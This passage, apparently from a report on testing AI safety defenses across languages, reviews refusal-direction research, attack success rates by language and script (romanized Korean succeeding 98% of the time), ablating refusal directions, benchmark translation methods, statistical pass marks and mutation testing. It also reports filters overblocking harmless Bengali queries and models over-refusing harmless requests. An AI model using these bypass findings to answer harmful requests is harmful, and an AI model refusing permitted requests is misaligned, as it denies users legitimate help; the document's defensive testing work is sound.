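Removing the direction shows that refusals depend on it, but not that every harmful request triggers it. Suppose a model refuses whenever a request scores above 10 along the direction. Harmful requests score 14 in English and 8 in Yoruba, and harmless ones score 3 in both. If researchers remove the direction, every score falls to zero and the model refuses nothing. If they add 4 to every score, the model refuses the harmful requests in both languages and still answers the harmless ones. Both interventions produce the same behavior in the two languages, even though the model answers harmful Yoruba requests when researchers don't intervene.

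Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that activations for harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart outside English. But their measure of this separation fits Yoruba poorly. In Llama, it is 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and only 0.22 to 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese, even though Llama refuses far more often in those three languages than in Yoruba. A tester could not have used this measure to find the language with the worst failures.

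*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, with three more languages. The model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

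Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language. That conclusion is a little too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance to 33% in English and 72% in Belarusian. The results fit a gradual decline in sharing across languages better than a clean split between them.

These compliance rates probably overstate the harm, because Ivanova counts every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance, even a confused reply in Tajik. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was about 25%, but 16% of attacks succeeded. Ivanova also checked the machine translations through related languages, such as Farsi for Tajik, and was least confident about Bashkir.

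In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) had native speakers correct harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They then measured how far the prompts moved a model's activations along the English refusal direction. For most combinations of model and language, the prompts moved activations less than a tenth as far as English prompts did. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. The main results come from a single layer, but Ivanova found that the Bashkir signal lined up best with English several layers later than the one used for English. Oppong and colleagues measured activations instead of answers, so their figures don't show how often the models refused.

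### Processing other languages through English

A model might also apply its English safety training to Thai if it partly converts Thai into English while processing it. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) looked for this kind of conversion with a "logit lens", which applies a model's final word-choosing step to its middle layers. While Llama 3.1 70B was writing a French sentence about a boat, the English words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared in the middle layers before the French ones came out. Small grammatical words mostly didn't pass through English. When the models wrote Mandarin, the share of words that did ranged from 41% in Aya, the most multilingual of the four models, to 71% in Gemma 2.

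This result depends on the method used to measure it. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) applied several methods to the same activations. The logit lens showed much more English than a method that compares activations with typical ones for each language. Models that were more multilingual generally showed less English. Nobody can observe a model's "internal language" directly, so the comparison can't show which method is right.

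Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, copied the activation at the end of one translation prompt into another prompt, one layer at a time. In Gemma 3 4B, copying from a prompt that asked for English switched most outputs to English from about layer 16, whatever text the activation came from. The meaning of the text carried over only from layer 17, and the choice between closely related languages such as Norwegian and Swedish came around layer 24. The order was the same in Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These were base models, without the later training that teaches a model to refuse, so the experiment supports the idea that models tend toward English in earlier layers, but not that refusals are shared across languages.

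Explicit reasoning in English doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse a harmful request. Sarvam-30B, an Indian model, writes out its reasoning before it answers. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found that when the model was working in Indian languages, 90% to 95% of the characters in that reasoning were basic Latin. The model still complied with some of the harmful requests.

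### Where the process breaks down

To refuse, a model has to recognize the harm and then act on it. Researchers disagree about which step fails outside English.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, attribute the failures to the second step. Across three models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in ten high-resource languages to 43.9% in six low-resource ones. A direction learned from the high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the low-resource ones, but the harmful requests scored lower, as in the invented Yoruba example. The researchers adjusted the threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each low-resource language, then strengthened the direction whenever a request scored above the new threshold. This raised refusals of harmful requests to 67.2%, and the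 models refused 12.7% of harmless ones.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless requests in that study were too easy to recognize. They trained a classifier on a model's English activations and tested it in other languages, first with ordinary harmless requests and then with harmless ones that sound dangerous. These are the results for Qwen2.5 7B, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

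| Language | Ordinary harmless requests | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Translation quality can't easily explain the whole drop, because the Telugu translations scored about as well as the Arabic and Vietnamese ones, where the classifier lost less than 0.04. But Balani and Panda also changed the harmful requests between the two tests, so the harmless ones may not account for the whole drop.

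The Amharic results of Aziz and colleagues also suggest that a model can fail to recognize harmful requests. Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so it was no more likely to refuse a request that was harmful. After the adjustment, it refused only 32.2% of the harmful requests.

*Minionese* may reconcile these findings, since it places the two failures in different groups of languages. The benchmark pairs each harmful request with a harmless one of similar structure and length. The three models mostly refused in its two best-resourced groups, which run from English to Japanese. Refusals fell sharply in the third group (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili). Llama mostly refused in 75% of language and rewording combinations in the second group, but in 31% in the third.

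For the third group, a classifier could detect harm from the models' activations, but the signal was usually too weak to trigger a refusal. In the lowest group, the signal faded, and for Yoruba and Zulu the classifier performed close to chance in the later layers. The groups are only a rough guide, because Llama complied with just 15% of translated requests in Hindi, while Qwen complied with 96% in Swahili.

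Script can matter as much as language. Attacks on Aya in ordinary Korean succeeded 14% of the time, but the same requests in Korean written in Latin letters succeeded 98% of the time. *Minionese* attributes this to the harm signal being lost before it reaches the refusal process. A developer who extends an English result to Korean would therefore also have to say which script the claim covers.

Kompella and Mahajan studied newer models and again found that the problem arose after the model had recognized harm. Sarvam's middle layers represented harm with nearly the same pattern in English and five Indian languages, with a similarity of about 0.9 out of 1. The change that produced a refusal came in later layers and was almost unrelated to that pattern. Sarvam sends each piece of text through a few of its 128 subnetworks, or "experts". In the middle of the model, the experts most closely linked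 to harm overlapped substantially between English and the Indian languages, but at the end they overlapped no more than expected by chance. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed the same loss of overlap. It complied with 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) reports a similar mismatch in three models and eight languages. The languages shared safety features most in the middle layers, but the signals that predicted harmful or safe answers were strongest in the late layers. English had the least in common with the other seven languages, which makes English results harder to generalize from. The analysis used only the five strongest features of each kind per layer, so the ranking could change with a larger set.

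These methods need access to a model's weights, so the evidence comes from open models, most of them small, and may not apply to the strongest commercial ones. Some commercial models, such as Grok, were least safe in English.

### When a smaller test is reasonable

When testing a model's own refusals, testers can justify using fewer items in languages the model handles well, because it uses some of the same internals across languages. Llama complied with 2.3% to 3.8% of harmful requests in French, Spanish, Italian, Dutch, German and Russian, close to its 1.9% in English. But it complied with 25.0% in Japanese and 29.2% in Korean, which also have plenty of text. Testers therefore need to run at least a small test in each language to find out whether its compliance rate is closer to the French or the Korean one. Fifty requests would be enough, since they would produce one or two failures at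 the French rate and about fifteen at the Korean rate.

Results from several languages are a better basis for prediction than results from English alone. Zhang and colleagues predicted the results for a hidden language fairly well using data from all the others. This gives some support for testing a tenth language lightly after testing nine thoroughly, but much less for testing only English.

A model's refusal direction is no evidence about what a separate safety filter catches, because the filter has its own weights and training. Training a filter in one language can help it in another, as it did with CREST, but WildGuard's failure in Tamil shows that a developer has to check this for each filter.

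Keyword rules transfer even less well to other languages. A rule that blocks the English word "bomb" does not match the Bengali word, however well the model behind it handles both.

Prompt injection needs its own evidence too, because an injected instruction, such as one to forward an email, may be harmless in itself. The experiments on refusal directions used openly harmful requests and did not test whether a model can distinguish its user's instructions from an attacker's.

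If a product combines a model with a filter, a good English score may not reflect how often the model refuses. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 harmful English requests and the filter stops 19 of those answers. The product looks 99% safe. If the model behaves identically in Bengali but the filter misses everything, the product is 80% safe in Bengali. A developer who wants to test Bengali less because the model uses the same internals for both languages would first have to test the model with the filter off.

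## Writing test items that are equally hard in every language

The cheapest way for a developer to get test items in Bengali is to machine-translate the English ones. But if translation turns the attacks into nonsense, a defense can look safer than it is, as in some of the experiments described earlier.

While building *LinguaSafe*, a safety benchmark of 45,000 entries in 12 languages, Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) found errors in 71% of a language model's plain translations into Bengali and 36% of those into Malay. A more careful process cut these rates to 12% and 3%.

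Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30% of well-written attacks in every language, and that every translation error makes an attack useless. These would be the measured attack success rates:

| | Bengali | Malay |
|---|---|---|
| Plain machine translation | 8.7% | 19.2% |
| After the careful process | 26.4% | 29.1% |

With plain translation, the model would look more than twice as safe in Bengali as in Malay, although it is equally unsafe in both. The real distortion is probably smaller, because LinguaSafe's error checklist includes awkward phrasing and wrong currencies, which can leave an attack intact. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers also found few of the MultiJail translations they read to be poor or unintelligible.

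Errors can also make an item harsher. *Aya Model* (2024) describes a test that used English sentence openings chosen because they were not toxic. After translation, an automatic scorer rated more of them as toxic in some languages than in others. Word order may explain some of this, since the first half of a Korean sentence can contain what would come in the second half in English. The scorer may also be stricter in some languages.

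Items written separately for each language can differ in difficulty too. Mustafa and Wu describe a set of hate speech detection contests in which the best system scored an F1 of 85 in Bodo, a low-resource Indian language, and 81 in English. The Bodo items were the easiest on average, and annotators agreed on them the most, so the higher score doesn't show that the software handled Bodo better.

### Telling a refusal from a failure to understand

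A well-written attack can still get a meaningless answer if the model barely knows the language. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *XL-SafetyBench*, therefore split failed attacks into two groups. An answer is "Ideal Safe" if the model recognized the harmful intent and refused, and "Neutral Safe" if the answer was irrelevant or incoherent. They report the Neutral Safe share next to the attack success rate. These invented results show why it matters:

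| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 8% | 8% |
| Refusals that recognize the harm | 90% | 25% |
| Irrelevant or incoherent answers | 2% | 67% |

The two models have the same attack success rate, but model B could become much more dangerous if its developer improves how well the model understands the language.

Choi and colleagues tested ten leading international models and 27 models built for particular countries. The international models hardly ever gave irrelevant answers. Among the local models, those with low attack success rates tended to have high Neutral Safe rates (correlation −0.81). Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because the two rates can't add up to more than 100%. But in a group of seven local models with attack success rates below 35%, four gave more irrelevant answers than proper refusals.

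The same measure can help find bad items. An item's wording needs checking if most models give irrelevant answers to it, but if a single model gives irrelevant answers to most items, the model is probably at fault. In XL-SafetyBench, the international models' low Neutral Safe rates suggest that the items were readable.

A model judge assigned these labels. It agreed with people on 82.9% of a sample of jailbreak answers from seven of the ten countries, so small differences between models may not be real.

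### Four ways to produce an item

| Method | Cost | Match with the English item | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | Very low | Close on paper, but errors vary by language | Slang, idioms, local harms |
| Checked translation | Low | Close, if someone repairs the errors | Local harms, everyday phrasing |
| Transcreation | Medium to high | Same purpose, but severity can drift | Harms that have no English original |
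| Native writing | Medium to high | Often none | Dialects and groups missing among the writers |

#### Machine translation

Safety items cause an unusual problem for machine translation because the translator may itself be a model trained to avoid harmful text. Mustafa and Wu report that the makers of one benchmark switched to another service after ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and changed some unsafe answers. The same phrase can also be translated accurately into one language but lose part of its meaning in another, as *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024) found.

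Developers often filter machine translations automatically, but the share they reject depends on how strict the filter is as well as on how many translations are wrong. *Jais 3* (2026), which presents an Arabic-centered model, translated a set of safety training data into Arabic and removed the 3.4% of rows that failed its checks. This is far below LinguaSafe's 71% for Bengali, but a lenient check would also reject few rows. The developers also paid native speakers to write more harmful prompts, covering requests that translation would miss.

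#### Checked translation

Having people check a sample is cheap. *PolyGuard* (2025) recruited 191 people at $12 an hour and had three people rate each of 50 items in each of 16 languages. If a rating took three minutes, that cost about $90 per language before fees. But with a sample of only 50, up to about 6% of a language's items could still be faulty even if the raters had found no errors.

A sample check also leaves errors in the items that nobody read. *IndicSafe* reviewed 720 translated prompts in 12 South Asian languages and replaced 28, including five of 60 in Tamil and one of 60 in Gujarati. It dropped a prompt from a language's set if the prompt still could not be translated after review. This keeps out bad items but means that the languages no longer have identical tests.

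Some items are also hard for people to translate. In *Lost in Localization* (2025), which introduced RabakBench, raters gave human translations from Singlish into Tamil only 3.30 out of 5, and machine translations 2.49. In Malay, both kinds scored about 4.1. The raters scored only 20 human translations per language, and Tamil had only two raters, but the result suggests that paying a translator would not have solved the problem in Tamil.

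#### Transcreation

LinguaSafe starts with a draft translation from Google Translate or a language model. A model then checks the draft for translation errors, checks whether it still tests the same risk, and rewrites it if it scores too low. Finally, native or near-native speakers review the result and adapt names, addresses, currencies and idioms. A second person reviews at least 10% of the entries, so most of the others may have only one human reviewer.

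The instructions let translators make an item more harmful but never less. This keeps them from softening attacks, but it can make items more severe in other languages than in English. A more openly harmful request may be easier to refuse, so the rule could make a model look safer in Bengali than it is. A fairer rule would require the same severity in every language, and items that were more or less severe than the English would be sent back.

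de Wynter, Watts and colleagues, in *RTP-LX*, relied on professionals. Their benchmark tests whether models recognize toxic text in 28 languages, with about 1,100 prompts in each. One transcreator per language adapted 1,000 English prompts, for $19 to $54 an hour depending on location and seniority. At three minutes per prompt, this would cost between $950 and $2,700 per language. Three annotators per language then rated the results, at $10 to $46.50 an hour. These are small sums for a company that sells a filter in 28 languages.

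The transcreators replaced American references where that made sense. In Haitian French, for example, they replaced George Washington with Toussaint Louverture. De Wynter and colleagues don't know how many prompts changed this way, because many references, such as Donald Trump, needed no replacement.

Local readers do not always find a transcreated item as severe as English readers find the original. *XDecideBench* (2026) compared 7,400 pairs of RTP-LX items, each pairing an English item with its counterpart for another language or region. On a five-point toxicity scale, the two groups of annotators gave the same rating only 45.7% of the time, and 16.7% of the pairs were at least two points apart. Some of this is ordinary disagreement, since annotators in the same language also differ. But the non-English ratings were about a quarter of a point lower on average, which random disagreement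 would not produce. Either the items had become milder or the local annotators were less offended by the same content.

#### Native writing

Test items for some harms have no English original to translate. XL-SafetyBench includes a Korean request for help with fraud involving *jeonse*, a large lump-sum deposit that tenants pay instead of monthly rent. For most languages, RTP-LX adds 50 to 100 handwritten prompts that contain no swearing, are hard to translate into English and could lead to an answer that offends native speakers. A list of toxic words caught these prompts about eight percentage points less often than the transcreated ones.

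Native items are harder to compare across languages. In XL-SafetyBench, attacks on the ten international models succeeded 57.0% of the time with Arabic prompts for the United Arab Emirates and 34.5% of the time with English prompts for the United States. The prompts differ in content as well as language, so this gap can't be attributed to Arabic. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of language from that of country.

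The choice of writers also limits what native items cover. According to Mustafa and Wu, the 12,000 Arabic prompts in *AraSafe* (Mubarak, Mohamed and Hawasly, 2025) came from 110 native speakers. About two-thirds of the speakers were from Egypt, and the other seven countries averaged only about five people each. The dialect labels don't make up for this, because software assigned them and they cover only broad regions, as *ArabicDialectSafety* (2026) points out. Far fewer than 12,000 of the prompts are attacks, and *SalamahBench* (2026) describes a curated subset of 1,254 harmful prompts.

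Native speakers may also write more formally than people usually type. Zaghouani, Aldous and Fejzullaj (2026), in *AlbanianLLMSafety*, present 2,951 short prompts, all written in standard Albanian. They warn that the benchmark may underestimate the risk because it leaves out slang and the two main dialects, Gheg and Tosk.

*IndoSafety* (2025) supports that concern. It includes 2,514 prompts in formal Indonesian, some adapted from existing tests and others about local matters such as separatism and the supernatural. People rewrote 500 of these in colloquial Indonesian, Javanese, Sundanese and Minangkabau. Mustafa and Wu report that models that seemed safe in formal Indonesian gave unsafe answers at substantially higher rates in the other four versions. The colloquial result is especially useful because only the style of the requests changed, not their content or language. A translator who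 turns casual English into polished Indonesian may therefore make the test easier to pass.

Finding and organizing native writers can be a bigger obstacle than their hourly pay. AfriHate, which covers 15 African languages, needed more than 20 institutions. For *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), a project that rewrote toxic sentences politely, researchers paid €20 an hour in Germany and $5.80 in Ethiopia.

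A sensible suite would use a shared set of transcreated items to compare languages and a separate set of native items to test for local harms. If one score combined both sets, a low result in Korean could mean either that the defense is weak in Korean or that it fails to recognize *jeonse* (rental deposit) fraud.

### One item from English to German

Take this invented English item: "Tell me how to cook the books at my food truck without the IRS noticing." The defense should refuse or flag it, because the user wants to falsify accounts. Here are four German versions:

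| Version | German text | What a German reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| Literal | Sag mir, wie ich die Bücher in meinem Foodtruck kochen kann, ohne dass die IRS es merkt. | How to boil books in a food truck without the IRS noticing |
| Too explicit | Sag mir, wie ich mit meinem Imbiss Steuern hinterziehen kann, ohne dass das Finanzamt es merkt. | How to evade taxes with a snack bar without the tax office noticing |
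| Transcreated | Sag mir, wie ich die Bücher von meinem Imbiss frisieren kann, ohne dass das Finanzamt es merkt. | How to doctor a snack bar's books without the tax office noticing |
| Harmless twin | Sag mir, wie ich die Bücher von meinem Imbiss führen muss, damit das Finanzamt nichts zu beanstanden hat. | How to keep a snack bar's books so that the tax office has no complaints |

German has no idiom about cooking books, so the literal version has lost its harmful meaning for most readers. A strong model might guess the English idiom behind it, but then the item would partly be testing English. (A good translation service would probably handle such a common idiom correctly in German. Similar mistakes are more likely with rarer slang or in languages with less text.)

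The second version keeps the harm but, unlike the English, names the crime outright, so a filter may catch it more easily. The transcreated version uses *frisieren*, which literally means to style hair and is German slang for doctoring accounts. It also replaces the American tax agency with the German one.

Translating the German back into English would be a poor check for this item. The literal version would probably come back as "cook the books", matching the original exactly, while the good version might come back as "doctor the books". Aziz and colleagues used an automatic similarity score for back-translations, which is useful for spotting missing text but could rate the literal version of this item above the good one.

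A better check is to show the transcreated item to a second German speaker who has not seen the English. This person writes down what the user wants, how serious the request is and whether a German would really type it. Someone reading the literal version might write "something about cookbooks". Someone reading the transcreated version should write "to hide income from the tax office" and rate it about as severe as English speakers rated the original. If the German rating is clearly higher or lower, the item goes back to the transcreator.

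The second speaker also checks that the twin is harmless. The twin shares most of its words with the attack, so a filter that flags both is probably reacting to the topic or the language. Testers need a matching twin in English, such as a question about keeping a food truck's books in order, so that they can compare false alarms between languages too.

Harmless twin prompts reveal overblocking, which can be severe. Mustafa and Wu cite an experiment in which filters that flag unusual-looking text blocked 87.1% of harmless Bengali queries. In *Scaling Arabic Safety Alignment by Regime Discovery*, models trained only on examples of refusals also refused AraSafe's harmless prompts. *Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2025) provides a precedent for such items, as its 5,799 questions include harmless requests that contain sensitive words.

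### Lessons from educational testing

School testing has faced the same problem for decades. PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, has to be about equally hard in Finnish and in Korean. In its standard procedure, one translator works from an English version and another from a French one, and a third person merges the two translations. Having two source languages helps translators notice which features of an item are quirks of English. Independent reviewers then check the result, and students try out the items before the main test.

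The International Test Commission's guidelines on translating and adapting tests call for a trial run and for statistical evidence that items work the same way in each group. Ronald Hambleton, who helped write them, described a test question that asked where a bird with webbed feet was most likely to live. The Swedish translation said "swimming feet", which gave away the answer.

Statisticians look for test items that are harder in one language by comparing people with the same overall ability. Suppose that, among students who got 30 of 40 questions right, 80% of the Swedish speakers but only 50% of the English speakers correctly answered a question about birds. Because the two groups are equally able overall, the question probably favors Swedish speakers. Statisticians call this differential item functioning. Zhang and colleagues' "cross-lingual safety gap" applies the same idea to AI models.

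AI testers can copy most of the translation procedure. They can commission two independent versions of an item, tell the translators what it is meant to test, and try it on a few models first. They also have an advantage over schools, because the same model can answer both versions many times without getting tired or remembering the first one.

PISA's statistics are harder to copy because PISA tests thousands of students in each country, while Zhang and colleagues had 16 models, many of them closely related. The method also can't detect a translator who softens every Swahili attack equally, because the models then appear safer in Swahili. A reviewer would probably need to read both Swahili and English to notice.

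Test makers in education often remove an item that behaves differently in one country, because they want a fair comparison between students. In a safety test, such an item may reveal a real weakness in the defense. If an attack succeeds in Javanese far more often than expected from the other results, someone who speaks Javanese should read the item before anyone deletes it. The testers should repair and rerun the item if its wording is wrong, and otherwise keep it and report the failure.

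## Test rules that stop an untested language from passing

Well-written test items can't protect Bengali speakers if the rules let a vendor leave Bengali out or mask a poor Bengali result with an average across languages. Software engineers have dealt with similar gaps for decades, and AI testers can borrow most of their rules.

### Declare the languages first

A tester can notice a missing language only if someone has listed the languages that should be covered. In ordinary conformance testing, the equivalent list is the implementation conformance statement, a checklist on which the vendor marks the parts of a standard that its product implements. Testers can use the completed checklist to choose which tests to run, according to *Conformance Testing*, a page from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. A separate checklist from W3C (2004) recommends requiring such a statement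 for any valid claim of conformance.

For an AI defense, the statement would name each human language the claim covers, with its script and any dialects, and the component, version and settings the claim applies to. One list per product is not enough, because filters in the same product may cover different languages, as AWS's do.

The test suite should include every language in which the product gives useful answers, whether or not the vendor claims to support it. Testers can find these languages with a short set of harmless questions. For an injection detector, the suite also needs to include the languages of the pages and documents the assistant reads.

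### Keep untested languages in the table

The results belong in a table of languages by type of attack, with an entry in every cell. This invented example is for a filter that may miss at most four of 181 attacks per cell:

| Language | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | Mixed with English | Prompt injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Pass (1 missed) | Pass (3 missed) | Does not apply | Pass (2 missed) |
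| Hindi | Pass (2 missed) | Fail (24 missed) | Not tested | Too few items (0 of 4 missed) |
| Swahili | Pass (4 missed) | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Yoruba | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The filter caught 96.7% of all test attacks but passed in only five of the 15 applicable cells. Yoruba stays in the table because the vendor claims to support it. Deleting the empty row would make the table look more complete, but Nigerian customers would no longer see that the filter wasn't tested in Yoruba.

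The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief recommends breaking results down further, by elicitation method (how the tester tried to draw out a harmful answer) as well as by language and type of harm. It also recommends reporting how much graders disagreed.

The brief also accepts that nobody can test more than 7,000 languages in depth, and suggests three tiers:

- Full evaluation for high-priority languages, chosen for their number of speakers, the presence of threat actors, the variety of language families and scripts, and the resources available.
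- Basic evaluation for some additional languages.
- A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, together with research to improve it.

It gives no item counts or pass marks for the tiers, so two companies could both follow it and run very different tests.

The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, and some of its advice suits only those risks. It recommends measuring how much a model helps attackers beyond what they could do without it, which requires a separate baseline for each language, such as what a web search in Korean would find. A test of whether a filter catches threats in Swahili doesn't need such a baseline. The high-priority languages would also differ for everyday harms such as fraud, where the number of users should matter more than the presence of hostile groups.

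Weapons tests have to stay private because their items can contain dangerous details. A developer can still publish a coverage table, which shows how many items each cell had and how the defense performed, without revealing the items. Privacy also helps keep the items out of training data. The Forum warns that if a model was trained on an English benchmark, translations of it may be compromised too, and recommends replacing items regularly.

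### Set the pass mark for each language

If a defense misses a share *m* of all attacks in a language, the chance that it misses none of *n* test items is (1 − *m*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For four items with no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate is 52.7%. A detector that catches all four Hindi injections in the test portion of BrowseSafe++ could therefore miss half of all Hindi injections. The limit falls just below 5% with 59 items and no misses, and just below 1% with 299.

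These numbers assume that the items are independent. Fifty-nine rewordings of one attack are worth little more than a single item.

A rule that allows no misses would fail many good defenses. A filter that misses only 1% of attacks would get through 59 items without a miss just 55% of the time. Allowing a few misses is fairer but takes more items:

| Misses allowed | Items to show a miss rate below 10% | Items to show a miss rate below 5% | Chance that a filter with a 1% miss rate passes the 5% test |
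|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 87% |
| 4 | 89 | 181 | 96% |

A tester could use these numbers to fill in the Forum's tiers, for example by requiring 181 attacks of each type in the high-priority languages and 61 plain requests as the safety floor. A language with fewer items would be marked "too few items", even if the defense caught all of them.

Claims of language parity need much larger samples, because the tester has to compare two uncertain rates. Suppose a filter misses 5% of attacks in English and 10% in Thai. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about 435 items in each language. With 59 items in each, the test would detect it less than one time in five, and a report of "no significant difference" would mean very little. (Running the same items in both languages can reduce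 the number needed, if the defense tends to miss the same ones.)

### Allow for luck when there are many languages

The more languages a tester compares with English, the likelier it is that one of them looks worse by chance. With 20 languages, each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, even if the defense works equally well in all of them. (The true figure is somewhat lower if all the comparisons use the same English results.)

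The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 20 languages, a gap then counts only if chance would produce one that large no more than 0.25% of the time, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. The correction also makes real gaps harder to detect, so the tester would need about 830 items per language instead of 435 to keep an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 5% and 10%.

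Another approach, which takes less testing, is to leave the first round uncorrected and retest any flagged language with new items. The first round would flag about one language by chance, and that language would have only a one-in-twenty chance of being flagged again. But a real gap would have to be detected twice, and if each round has an 80% chance of detecting it, both rounds will do so only 64% of the time.

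A bad defense can also reach a pass mark by luck. If a certificate requires a pass in all 20 languages, no correction is needed, because a defense that is over the limit in even one language has at most a 5% chance of passing. A certificate that lists only the languages in which a defense passed is easier to get by luck. If the defense were exactly at the limit in all 20, the chance that at least one language made the list would again be close to 64%. Applying the same correction raises the minimum number of items without a miss from 59 to 117.

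A good defense can also fail by chance. A filter with a 1% miss rate in every language would pass the 181-item test in all 20 languages only about 48% of the time. It therefore makes sense to publish a result for each language instead of a single verdict, and to allow a second run with new items if the tester publishes both results.

### Harmless twins and over-blocking

A pass mark based only on the share of attacks caught rewards a filter for blocking too much. Most filters score each message and flag those above a threshold, so a vendor whose filter handles a language poorly can lower the threshold for that language until the filter passes. In Thai, for example, a filter might catch 88% of attacks and flag 6% of harmless messages at one threshold, but catch 97% of attacks and flag 24% of harmless messages at a lower one.

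The remedy is a second limit, on how many harmless twins the filter flags in each language, measured in the same run and at the same settings. If the limits were 5% missed and 10% flagged, neither Thai setting would pass, and the vendor would have to improve the filter. The table above shows that testing 89 twins is enough to establish a false-positive rate below 10%, provided the filter flags no more than four. A 10% limit is generous for a service whose traffic is almost all harmless, but a stricter limit would require more twins.

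A model can also make fewer errors of one kind and more of the other. Mustafa and Wu report that in LinguaSafe's tests, Claude gave harmful answers less often in Arabic and Thai than in English, but refused harmless requests more often. On a test that contains only attacks, this would look like a plain improvement. The filters for unusual text that blocked most harmless Bengali queries also blocked 97.9% of harmless queries that mixed languages, so a suite with code-switched attacks also needs harmless code-switched counterparts.

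### Check the grader, the model and the filter separately

Testers can score a filter without a judge because they already know which items are attacks. When testers use a model judge to grade a model's answers, the Frontier Model Forum says they should validate the judge separately for each language and cultural context before relying on it.

Random sampling is a slow way to test a judge. To show that a judge misses fewer than 5% of harmful answers, testers need at least 59 harmful answers, and the judge must catch all of them. If the model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, people would have to read about 2,950 answers to find that many. Collecting harmful answers from a poorly defended model, having native speakers confirm them, and mixing them with harmless ones is quicker. The set should include answers that open with a warning before they help, since the judge missed these in the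 international tests.

The model and the filter need separate rows in the results. The finished product also needs its own test, because its miss rate can't be calculated from the other two. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 20% of Tamil attacks and the filter misses 5% of the same attacks. If their failures were unrelated, 1% of attacks would get past both. If the filter missed only attacks that also succeed against the model, perhaps because both fail on the same slang, the figure would be 5%. If they failed on entirely different attacks, it would be zero.

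### Run the suite on a defense that should fail

Testers can also check the suite itself through mutation testing, in which software engineers plant faults in a working program and see whether the tests catch them. Under the rule in *Towards Safety-Aware Mutation Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), a suite is adequate if it catches every planted fault that changes the program's behavior, and any such fault it misses shows a blind spot.

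For language coverage, the most important planted fault is a defense that works only in English:

1. Take a filter that works reasonably well in all the claimed languages.
2. Make a copy with a language detector in front. The copy screens English text as usual and labels everything else safe without reading it.
3. Confirm that the copy misses attacks in the other languages that the original catches.
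4. Run the whole suite on both, with the usual pass marks.
5. Reject the suite if the English-only copy passes. If the original fails, find out whether the suite is too harsh or the original is weaker than expected.

The suite of 1,000 attacks described at the start fails this check, because an English-only filter can pass the suite. To run the same check on a suite for refusal training, testers could send English requests to the normal model and requests in other languages to a copy with its refusal direction removed.

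#### Harder faults

An English-only defense is the easiest fault to catch, and a suite that catches it may still miss others. Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in a benchmark for AI-written GPU programs, described in *Measuring the Checker*. They planted 10,303 faults and kept the 7,384 that at least one valid input could expose. The benchmark's official check missed 16.9% of these overall, but it missed 8.7% of the arithmetic faults, the textbook kind, and 78.6% of the faults in numerical precision. Trying the check on only a few arithmetic faults would have made it look much more reliable than it was.

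A language suite therefore needs a range of planted faults, each aimed at a different rule:

| The faulty defense | What should catch it |
|---|---|
| Ignores everything except English | The pass mark for each language |
| Ignores only Swahili | The Swahili row |
| Ignores Hindi in Latin letters | A separate row for that script |
| Ignores jailbreaks in every language but English | The jailbreak column |
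| Flags everything that isn't English | The harmless twins |

Adding more test items won't reveal a fault if they are all of a kind that can't expose it. In some of the programs that Du and colleagues studied, one step turns negative numbers into zero. The official inputs were never negative, so deleting the step didn't affect the results, however many inputs the check used. Likewise, adding more English attacks won't reveal that a filter doesn't screen Swahili text.

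A few well-chosen test items can catch more faults than a larger set. Du and colleagues selected inputs based on which faults they exposed. Two of these inputs per problem caught 98.0% of the faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. Two inputs still caught 94.8% of the faults that the team had held back from the selection.

They also show why the working original has to pass. They reconstructed a harsher recipe from its description in an earlier paper, and it rejected correct programs 107 times. A language suite could have the same flaw if its Tamil attacks were so garbled that no reasonable filter would flag them.

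#### Who plants the faults

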